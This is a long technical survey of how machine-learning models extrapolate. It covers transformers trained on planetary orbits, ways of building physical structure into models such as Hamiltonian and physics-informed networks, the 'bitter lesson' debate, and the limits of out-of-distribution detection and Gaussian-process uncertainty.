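*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit transformer's failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86, and the recovered positions for a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle.

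More bins make the map harder to learn. In small experiments on waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. By that formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

They then trained new transformers on simulated orbits and added three inductive biases one at a time.

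The first was spatial smoothness. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points were similar from the start.

With continuous coordinates, small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own outputs, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues solved this instability by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

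The third bias was temporal locality: they let the network see only the two most recent positions. Under Newton's laws, if the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the sun. In this experiment's units, with a time step of 0.2, the pull shifts a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 per step and a planet at distance 2 by about 0.01. To predict well, a network given only two positions must calculate this shift accurately, so it has to compute the force or something equivalent.

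| Positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When a network was given 100 positions, linear probes recovered the lengths and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force much less well. Such a network seems to do what Kepler did, fitting a curve to past positions and extending it. As Liu and colleagues lengthened the context from 2 to 100, the networks became steadily less Newtonian and more Keplerian. The Keplerian networks forecast better over long horizons because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

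### What the reply explains about the original failure

The result shows that orbit data can lead a transformer to either account, depending on choices that look like technical details. The two accounts are nearly equivalent on orbits like those in training, so Vafa and colleagues could not have used low prediction error to tell which one their model had learned. Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and on this view the transformer had learned a valid world model, though not the one the testers were looking for.

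The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The ellipses appeared in new networks with continuous coordinates, not in the transformer that failed the original test. The poor map of the bins also can't fully explain that failure. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have precise information about position in some form, even if a linear probe can't read it. A poor map would make it harder to learn forces from a few labels, but not impossible.

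The two-position fix is also not fully general. Every orbit in the new experiment had a sun of the same mass, whereas in the original data the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten. The mass can't be inferred from two positions, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three. If the sun's mass doubled, the two-position network would go on applying the old force. Liu and colleagues also chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs two positions, although they describe their three biases as simple and general, requiring little knowledge of the law.

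Which account is better depends on the use. A long context gives better predictions of more orbits around the same sun, but Liu points out that continuing a curve fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply. He and his colleagues speculate that reliable predictions far outside the training data require learning the mechanism. They found force information in their networks, but did not run the inductive bias probe or try the networks on a new kind of system.

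In a larger follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the original failure. They trained transformers of about the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned them on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Ordinary training gave an average of 0.34. Measuring positions relative to the star, and also training the network to predict how its internal signals change over time, raised the average to 0.54, still far below the score of 1 that Newton's law would give. The comparison is based on a single training run of each kind.

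Christou and colleagues also found that a model's forecasts can become more accurate but less physically consistent, so testers need to check both. Angular momentum, which for a planet is its mass times its distance from the star times its sideways speed, stays constant along a real orbit. With relative positions, the extra training on internal signals cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14, but it increased the drift in the predicted orbits' angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.73 on their scale.

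### Language models and laws that nobody names

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. According to the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the formulas that best fitted the answers depended on one of the masses and not on the distance. But the test used only five solar systems, so a formula can fit fairly well just by giving each system its own value. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the models did within each orbit.

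Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so later tests use invented physics. *DiscoverPhysics*, by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), has 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, such as gravity that fades faster than normal or comes partly from invisible particles. A model chooses experiments, observes how particles move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new trajectories. It must do well on both to pass. The best of eleven models passed about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed in worlds where something was hidden. The model that predicted trajectories most accurately did not give the best explanations.

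The inductive bias probe can only test for a world model that the tester has already postulated, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a tester has to think of force before training a linear probe to look for it. For a model of cells or economies, perhaps nobody has thought of the right candidate, and a failed probe rules out only the one that the tester tried.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models in a simulated room where they could push balls and boxes around and build instruments. One physical law had been changed in 14 of the 15 scenes, but the models were not told to look for a law or that the physics might be unusual. GPT-6-Astra found the changed law and supported it with experiments in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%). None of the other eleven models did both in any run, although Claude Opus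 5 identified the law without adequate evidence in 16.7% of its runs. When GPT-6-Astra was given an explicit task and a clue about the scene, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%). Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

In one scene, a steady force drives a red ball north, and pushing any object suspends the force for a short time. GPT-6-Astra observed the ball restart without a push, dropped its planned collision test, and measured the delay between a push and the force's return until it worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued its planned tests.

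## Building known structure and physical laws into a model

The language models in the simulated room had to discover a law themselves, but engineers often know something about a process before they train a model on it, for example that it repeats every day or conserves energy. Such a claim about how the data arise is a structural assumption, and there are five common ways to build one into a model.

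- Transform the inputs or outputs, for instance with logarithms. This is cheap, and with a foundation model whose weights are fixed it may be the only way.
- Restrict the model class, for instance to straight lines. A small class needs little data, and if it contains the true rule, its predictions can be right at any distance from the data.
- Impose a symmetry or conservation law through the architecture. The property then holds for every input, and the designer doesn't need to know the rest of the rule.
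- Penalise violations of a known equation during training. This suits problems with a trusted equation and few measurements.
- Search for a formula. The designer supplies only a menu of possible terms, and people can read and check the result.

### Kepler's third law as a straight line

Kepler's third law gives the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star, from its average distance a and the star's mass M. With T in years, a in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, and M in multiples of the sun's mass,

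T = a^1.5 / M^0.5

Taking logarithms turns this into

log T = 1.5 × log a − 0.5 × log M

Linear regression can learn this rule by estimating two slopes and a constant. Aguilar and colleagues tried it on planets around other stars in a NASA catalogue. They trained on 1,881 planets less than 0.5 astronomical units from their stars and tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 astronomical units away. A planet orbiting a star like the sun takes 129 days to complete an orbit at the shorter of those distances and 89 years at the longer.

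| Model and inputs | Error inside the range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network, plain distance and mass | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Network, logarithms | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| TabPFN, plain distance and mass | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| TabPFN, logarithms | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| Linear regression, logarithms | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Sparse regression, logarithms | 3.9% | 2.1% |

The regression estimated the slopes as 1.493 and −0.493. At distance 20, the error in the first slope makes the predicted period only about 2% too short.

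The network with logarithms had the right inputs and fitted the nearby planets almost as well as the regression. But its units level off for large inputs, while log T keeps rising in a straight line. Taking logarithms made the rule linear but did not bias the network toward linear functions.

These data are less independent of Kepler's third law than they look, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period and use the law to calculate its distance from its star. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table* warns that a row may combine different sources and contain calculated values. So the regression may partly have recovered a formula that astronomers had already applied. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they all used the same data.

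### Searching for a formula

Sparse regression, the best method in the table, starts with a list of candidate terms. It fits a coefficient to each term, drops the terms with small coefficients, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms are dropped. On the planet data, it kept two terms. Symbolic regression, which produced the odd force formulas for the orbit transformer, also searches over ways of combining operations.

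The choice of candidate terms is itself an assumption. When Aguilar and colleagues supplied the logarithm of the distance but the plain mass, sparse regression had an error of 5.3% on nearby planets and over 9,999% on distant ones. They suggest screening input formats by sparse regression's error outside the training range. Across 35 combinations of rule and format, this error was below 0.0001 whenever they had labelled the format correct and above 0.09 otherwise. But like near-boundary validation, this screening requires correct answers from outside that range.

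### Reactions, genes and stained tissue

Aguilar and colleagues ran similar experiments in three other fields. In the first, they simulated two reacting chemicals. The concentration x₁ of one of them changes at the rate

0.5 − 0.1x₁ − x₁x₂

where the terms stand for a steady inflow, an outflow, and a reaction that needs both chemicals. The training concentrations ran from 0.4 to 1.2 and the test concentrations from 0 to 2. The lowest rate in the training range is −1.06, but when both concentrations are 2, the rate is −3.7.

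Linear regression on x₁ and the product x₁x₂ recovered all three constants and had 0.0% error outside the training range. A network with the same inputs had 16.9% error there, and one with the plain concentrations had 24.4%. Inside the range, no method's error exceeded 1.4%. This is an easy case for regression, because the simulated rates follow the formula exactly and only three numbers are unknown.

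In the DNA experiment, the task was to predict whether a stretch of 300 letters codes for a protein. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, so coding stretches have a statistical pattern that repeats every three letters. They also contain few of the groups that mark the end of a protein, and the amino acids they specify occur in typical proportions. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers on yeast DNA, with and without features that measure these properties, and tested them on five other species.

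The score was the probability that a model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the five new species, an ordinary transformer scored between 0.46 and 0.82. Adding the rhythm of three raised the range to 0.72 to 0.92, and adding all three properties raised it to 0.75 to 0.96. The lowest scores were all on the tuberculosis bacterium, whose DNA has a very different mix of letters from yeast's.

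The features also raised the score on yeast itself, from 0.75 to 0.96, so the gain wasn't specific to unfamiliar species. The ordinary transformer was trained on only 10,000 stretches of yeast DNA, and a large model trained on many genomes might have learned the same patterns without the added features.

The third experiment used microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which stain their tissue differently. The task was to recognise tumours. Networks trained on images from three of the hospitals were tested on a fourth, and Aguilar and colleagues compared several ways of treating colour:

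| Treatment of colour | Accuracy, familiar hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | Ranking score, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 68.2% | 0.754 |
| Physical model of the dyes | 97.6% | 94.1% | 0.984 |
| Standardising each image | 97.8% | 94.1% | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes in training | 96.8% | 91.4% | 0.969 |
| One fixed colour change for all images | 98.4% | 57.7% | 0.631 |

The physical method uses the law of light absorption to estimate how much of each dye every pixel contains, then redraws the image with standard dye colours. The alternative, which uses no knowledge of dyes, rescales the red, green and blue values of each image to the same average and spread, and it worked just as well. Both methods assume that an image's overall colour is unrelated to whether it shows a tumour. The benefit seems to come from this assumption, which would worsen results on a task where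 overall colour matters.

A developer who chose by accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have picked no treatment. But the result comes from a single new hospital, and another might differ in ways unrelated to colour.

### Predicting untested combinations

Restricting the model class can also help when each input is familiar but the combination is new. For example, a laboratory may have tested many drugs one at a time and want to predict the effect of two together. A model that assumes the effects add up can make this prediction from single-drug data, but it will be wrong if the drugs interact.

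*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) allows some interaction. In a simple case of its model, the response is g(x₁ + x₂ + noise), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses and g is an unknown curve. If g is the exponential function and the noise is zero, the response is 1 with no drug and 2.7 with one unit of either drug alone. Adding the two effects predicts 4.4 for one unit of each, but the correct response is e², or 7.4.

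The spread of the single-drug results helps tell these cases apart. Because the noise enters before the curve is applied, results scatter more widely where the curve is steep. The noise also pushes some single-drug results into the part of the curve that a combination would reach.

Šola and colleagues prove that single-drug data can determine the response to combinations under certain assumptions, including that the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise. Their neural network does not enforce all of them. The noise assumption matters most, because if measurement error is only added to the response at the end, the spread of the responses carries no information about the curve.

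### When the assumption is partly wrong

A good representation can fail with the wrong type of model, as the network with logarithms did on distant planets. In a test by Aguilar and colleagues, linear regression failed and a network did well. The target was sin(x)cos(2x), which equals (sin(3x) − sin(x))/2, and the inputs were the sines and cosines of x and 2x. Linear regression can only add these inputs together, which never produces sin(3x), and its error outside the training range was about 82%. A network can in effect multiply them, and its error was 2.5%. The regression's failure is easy to catch because it can't fit the training data either, while the network's failure on the planets didn't show up in training.

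Too little data for the number of inputs is also easy to detect. Aguilar and colleagues generated data from several angles, gave a network the exact sine and cosine of each, and tested it one full cycle beyond the training range. When the output depended on four angles jointly, training on 81 examples was useless, but the network explained about 66% of the variation with 256 examples and 99% with 625. With six angles, it needed 15,625 examples to reach 99%. Since 625 is 5⁴ and 15,625 is 5⁶, ten angles would need nearly ten million examples at the same rate. Far fewer are needed when only a few of the angles interact at a time. When data were short, accuracy was equally poor inside the training range, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem.

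An error in the assumed frequency can be harder to notice. With two angles, Aguilar and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine of x by those of 0.9x or 1.1x:

| Frequency assumed | Error inside the range | Error one cycle later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.1 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| None (plain angles) | 0.012 | 0.554 |

At 0.9 times the true frequency, one cycle of training data covers nine tenths of a circle. Each input has its own point on the circle, so the network can fit the data. In the next cycle, most inputs land on points used by training inputs from a ninth of a cycle too early, and the network repeats the outputs it learned for them. At 1.1 times the true frequency, the training data go round the circle more than once, so some inputs that need different outputs share a point. This raises the error inside the training range as well as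 outside it. Both wrong frequencies did better than no assumption of periodicity, but one that is slightly too low is more dangerous because the fit to the training data may not reveal the mistake.

Supplying structure for only some of the inputs produced larger errors than supplying none. With four angles, the error one cycle later was 0.009 when all four had the right transformation and 0.353 when none did. With one, two or three transformed, it was 0.503, 0.599 and 0.535. Errors within the training range were all below 0.02. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the output multiplies contributions from all four angles, so one badly handled angle can spoil the result. This explains why partial structure didn't help, but not why it increased the error. The difference hardly matters in practice, because always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.246, lower than in every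 case except the full transformation.

The results were similar on the real planets. TabPFN's error on distant planets was 7,188% when it received the plain distance and the logarithm of the mass, compared with 70% when it received no logarithms. Its error on nearby planets was 4.4% in both cases.

### What a Hamiltonian network guarantees

In the radial example from Rocha and colleagues, the built-in symmetry protected the model at new angles but not at new distances. Hamiltonian neural networks build in the conservation of energy instead. They are named after a way of writing mechanics in which one function H(q, p) gives the total energy of a system from its position q and momentum p. The motion follows from the slopes of H:

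rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

A Hamiltonian network learns H and calculates the motion from these equations. As the system moves, H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0

so it stays constant whatever function the network has learned. Rocha and colleagues describe this as exact conservation of energy combined with an approximate trajectory. But the conserved quantity is the energy function the network learned, which may differ from the true energy. The calculation also moves forward in small steps, which add errors of their own.

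In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one of almost the same size on the same simulated pendulum swings. After about 16 swings, the true energy had drifted by 0.0091 in the ordinary network's predictions and by 0.0002 in the Hamiltonian network's, 42 times less. The Hamiltonian network's drift levelled off within the first swing.

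The Hamiltonian network's error in the pendulum's position and momentum kept growing, however. Its average squared error was more than 1,500 times larger after 16 swings than after a third of a swing, although still 16 times smaller than the ordinary network's. A predicted pendulum can have exactly the right energy but be in the wrong place, for example if its swings are slightly too slow. On simulated planetary orbits, Kemunto and colleagues found that the Hamiltonian network's angular momentum also drifted less than the ordinary network's, by a factor of about four. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the learned H need not be the same in every direction.

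These tests ran for a long time but stayed within the training range of energies. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) tested energies above that range, comparing an ordinary Hamiltonian network with a version that has separate parts for kinetic and potential energy. In the table, an error of 1 is about what a model would get by always predicting the average state.

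| System | Ordinary, familiar energies | Ordinary, higher energies | Separated, familiar energies | Separated, higher energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.00003 | 1.3 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000003 |
| Double pendulum | 0.04 | 1.7 | 0.000003 | 0.000008 |
| Chain of masses and springs | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.005 | 0.065 |

The ordinary network obeyed Hamilton's equations at every energy but still failed above its training range. A faster pendulum has more momentum, but its position stays on the same circle, so momentum was the only input outside that range. The ordinary network had to extrapolate how energy depends on momentum, whereas the separated version has the correct dependence, momentum squared, built in. In the chain, higher energies also stretch the springs further than in training. The network had to learn the force of a stretched spring from data, and its error rose 13-fold.

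Li and colleagues also explain why an accurate energy function may not be enough even at energies covered by the training data. The motion depends on the slopes of H, and small, rapid ripples in H can have steep slopes. An error of 0.001 × sin(100q) changes the energy by at most 0.001 but the force by up to 0.1.

The system must also obey the conservation law built into the model. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, but a standard Hamiltonian network would predict that it swings forever. The kind of motion in the training data matters too. Some earlier Hamiltonian networks predicted chaotic motion at new settings, but *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) points out that their training data already contained chaotic orbits.

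### Equations as penalties

Physics-informed neural networks treat a known equation as a goal of training. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating machine learning in physics, gives the usual form of the quantity that training minimises:

error on the data + λ × violation of the equation

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes violations of the equation. For example, if a quantity y decays according to dy/dt = −y, training computes (dy/dt + y)² at chosen times and pushes it towards zero.

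Because the whole network is still fitted, the penalty does not guarantee that the network satisfies the equation. It makes violations small only at the chosen times and, if training goes well, between them. If those times run from 0 to 2, nothing makes the network satisfy the equation at time 5. The method's main advantage is that the designer can add penalty points up to time 5 without any new measurements. The network can be accurate far from the data if the equation is correct and the penalty points extend that far.

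This distinction makes it hard to interpret claims that physics-informed networks extrapolate. *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) cites several studies with accurate solutions just outside the training data. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) reduced the error in the extrapolation region by an average of 40% on three equations, but most of the error remained.

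A model that learned the forces in relaxed molecules may predict nonsensical energies for highly strained ones. *Learning Biomolecular Motion* (2025) recommends building the correct behaviour at extremes into the architecture, and falling back on a physical formula where the model is very uncertain.

### The bitter lesson

All of this takes expert effort, and Sutton (2019) argues in a well-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that the effort is wasted in the long run. Looking back on 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods that use computation win by a large margin. In his view, building in human knowledge can help within one research project, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods eventually do better. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks summarizes Sutton as saying that more computation and less built-in knowledge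 have always won.

Results since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton's view. The finding above that the physical model of dyes was no better than a generic rescaling of colours also supports it. Larger training sets reduce the need to extrapolate, because a model trained on slides from hundreds of hospitals would seldom encounter an unfamiliar stain. A model with incorrect hand-built structure can also perform worse than a model with none.

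Aguilar and colleagues reply that pretraining hides the structural assumption but does not remove it. TimesFM, for example, extended a polynomial as if it were a wave, and its users might not learn of that assumption until it failed.

Aguilar and colleagues also tested whether training finds the right structure when the network can represent it. They trained three kinds of network to predict labels that repeat after a fixed number of positions (the period). When the inputs encoded the correct period, the error on later positions was at most 0.2%. When the networks had to learn the period, average errors ranged from 5.5% to nearly 100%, depending on the network and the period. Many of these networks had made no errors on the training positions.

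Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that if a model does not work out the structure itself, a person has to put it in, which limits what scale alone can achieve. The argument is weakest in its assumption that the model will not work out the structure. GPT-6-Astra worked out an altered physical law in some of its runs, and a language model given columns labelled "distance" and "period" can suggest taking logarithms without help. The experiments behind the reply used small networks and two foundation models for numerical data, so they are poor evidence about what the largest general models can work out.

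Sutton is probably right that people will supply less and less of the structure by hand. The assumptions would then come from somewhere else, but users would still need to know what they are. Collecting more data is usually better than designing an architecture if the data can cover the intended use. When no such data exist, as with a climate that has not yet occurred, users can at least check a stated law, which is one reason to keep physics-based weather models.

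## How to tell when a model is extrapolating

A learned system usually returns an answer for every input, without indicating whether its training data cover that input. Users may want it to abstain when its answer would be unreliable, but this requires a way to identify such inputs. Most developers look for a warning signal in the trained network, because this requires no knowledge of the process that generated the data. The alternative is to start from a stated assumption, such as a prior or a physical law.

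### Signals from the trained network

Four signals are in wide use:

- Confidence is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any of its classes. Developers treat low confidence as a warning.
- Feature distance compares inputs by their features, the numbers that a network computes just before it chooses a class. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class. It counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training examples vary little.
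- Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the answers of separately trained networks.
- Likelihood is the probability that a generative model, one trained to imitate the data, gives to the input itself.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these signals measures whether an input comes from a different population. Confidence, for instance, depends on how much higher the model scores one familiar class than the others, and an unfamiliar input can also produce a large gap.

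In one test, a small image network learned to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance was then used to detect photographs of dogs, a class absent from training. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random dog photograph as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a random photograph from the training classes, was 0.537. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

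A network trained only to separate cats from airplanes and trucks had no reason to learn how dogs differ from cats. The features that set cats apart from those vehicles are much the same in dogs. A model's confidence can also fail to reveal extrapolation. A network that Li and colleagues trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

### The oracle experiment

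Li and colleagues tested how much a better distance formula could help. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed features for both ImageNet photographs and OOD images. They then trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to tell the two groups apart from these features. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody has labelled examples of the OOD inputs in advance.

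On photographs of everyday things outside the 1,000 classes, even the oracle made many mistakes. With the features of a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still below 0.95. (The oracle is only a stand-in for the best possible detector, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.)

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of OOD input. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the OOD images, and the best choice for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

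### Confident strangers and doubtful acquaintances

Using low confidence to detect extrapolation produces both false alarms and misses. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so several labels are reasonable and the network's confidence is low, even though the images are like those it was trained on. Confidence separated these photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs.

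Li and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, set so that the system accepts 95% of familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the system accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images.

They report a similar result for a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, a source absent from its training. Accepting them was not necessarily a mistake, because the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training pairs and the model may have classified many of them correctly. Detecting a new source is a different task from detecting a wrong answer, and users often care more about wrong answers. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that a system handle mild covariate shift, such as images from another hospital, instead of merely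 flagging it.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, whereas an ordinary network ends training with a single set. The distribution starts as a prior and narrows as data arrive. To measure uncertainty, the developer draws several sets of weights from it and compares their predictions. Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, but a handful of trained networks, called an ensemble, can approximate the distribution with much less computation.

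Researchers hope that the networks will agree where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that the distribution over weights narrows towards a single set as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the disagreement would disappear, but out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs would still exist. They tested this on a classifier for images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer. As the training set grew, the classifier got worse at detecting OOD images.

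Ensembles have a second weakness, regardless of the amount of data. ReLU networks all extrapolate in straight lines, so the members of an ensemble can give the same wrong answer.

### Why likelihood is not enough

An input can be rare in the training data and still come from the training distribution, so a low likelihood doesn't show that an input is OOD, even though likelihood seems closest to the right quantity. Suppose familiar inputs are drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −3 a low likelihood, so a detector based on likelihood flags it as OOD. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under the familiar curve than under the OOD curve.

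In this example, which is based on one in the paper, the perfect model detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that treats larger numbers as more likely to be OOD scores 0.92, although it does not usefully describe the familiar data. Building that detector requires knowing whether OOD inputs tend to be larger or smaller than familiar ones.

Likelihood also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. A training set might contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies gives every dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat's, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect birds.

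### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Developers can also show the network some out-of-distribution examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with a third class, "anything else", that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

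Another method, outlier exposure, trains a network to assign low confidence to a large collection of images from outside its training distribution. This improved detection of unfamiliar images on most of the collections tested. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or newly collected images of the familiar classes, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many kinds of images.

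A network's own signals can still catch some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with little computation. Across 54 image networks, those that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were generally also better at detecting OOD images by their confidence, and pretraining on many classes helped further. But a user cannot infer that an input is safe just because the detector did not flag it.

### What the learnability theorems forbid

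Detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are trained only on familiar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this can be enough. It defines OOD detection as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions that might occur.

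Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the training and outside distributions could be any pair, because the two may overlap and the same input could then come from either. A small blue cube looks the same whether it comes from the toymaker's box or from another factory. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the distributions never overlap. In that case, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

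Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which added assumptions make detection possible. They also distinguish a weaker standard, under which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, from a stronger one, under which a fixed number must be enough for every distribution the assumptions allow.

| What the user assumes | Weaker standard | Stronger standard |
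|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD inputs never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points) | Impossible with two or more input numbers | Impossible |
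| No overlap, a convex region, and familiar inputs spread over it with a density | Possible | Impossible |

The basic method is to accept an input only if no OOD distribution allowed by the assumptions could have produced it. Suppose the toymaker has seen blocks 4, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, and assumes that foreign blocks always differ in width from familiar ones by more than 1 centimetre. If the assumption holds, the toymaker can accept any block within 1 centimetre of a known width without ever accepting a foreign one. This rule will reject some familiar blocks, but less often as the toymaker sees more of them.

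If the toymaker assumes convexity instead, every width between 4 and 8 centimetres is familiar and every other width is suspect. This rule accepts a block of 6.5 centimetres and flags one of 8.5, while the gap rule does the opposite. The three blocks seen so far don't favour either rule, because both assumptions are partly about blocks the toymaker hasn't seen.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. Suppose our assumptions restrict where inputs can fall but not how often they fall there. If arbitrarily large sets of inputs can still be divided into familiar and foreign in every possible way, no fixed number of examples is enough. They suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap. Anyone who relies on a detector should be able to name the property it depends on.

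### Uncertainty from an explicit prior

A detector evaluates the input, but a user normally needs to know how uncertain the output is. A prior over rules can provide an estimate of this uncertainty because it specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related.

A Gaussian process is a widely used prior of this kind. Suppose that, before any measurement, two values of an unknown function, f(1) and f(2), each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior also specifies their covariance, which measures how closely they move together. Learning f(1) reveals f(2) exactly if the covariance is 1, and nothing about f(2) if it is 0.

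A Gaussian process extends this to all inputs at once. The kernel, a formula k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs x and x′. The outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a multidimensional bell curve with those covariances.

Now suppose that someone measures f(1) without noise and gets the value y. The rules for bell curves give the updated mean and variance at any other x:

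mean = y × k(x, 1) / k(1, 1)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, 1)² / k(1, 1)

The variance starts at its prior value, k(x, x), and falls by the part that the measurement explains. What it falls to depends on the kernel. Three common choices are:

- The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), relates outputs more closely when their inputs are close together. Its length-scale, the distance over which the relation fades, is 1 here.
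- The kernel x × x′ describes straight lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, where the slope w has a prior variance of 1.
- The periodic kernel exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/2)) describes functions that repeat every 2 units, again with a length-scale of 1.

With the squared-exponential kernel, k(2, 1) is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, so the variance at x = 2 is 1 − 0.61² = 0.63. At x = 3 the covariance is 0.14, so the variance is 0.98. With the linear kernel, k(2, 2) is 4 and k(2, 1) is 2, so the variance at x = 2 is 4 − 2² = 0. The next table gives all the results for a measured value of 1.

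| Prior | Mean at x = 2 | Variance at x = 2 | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Line through the origin | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Periodic, period 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

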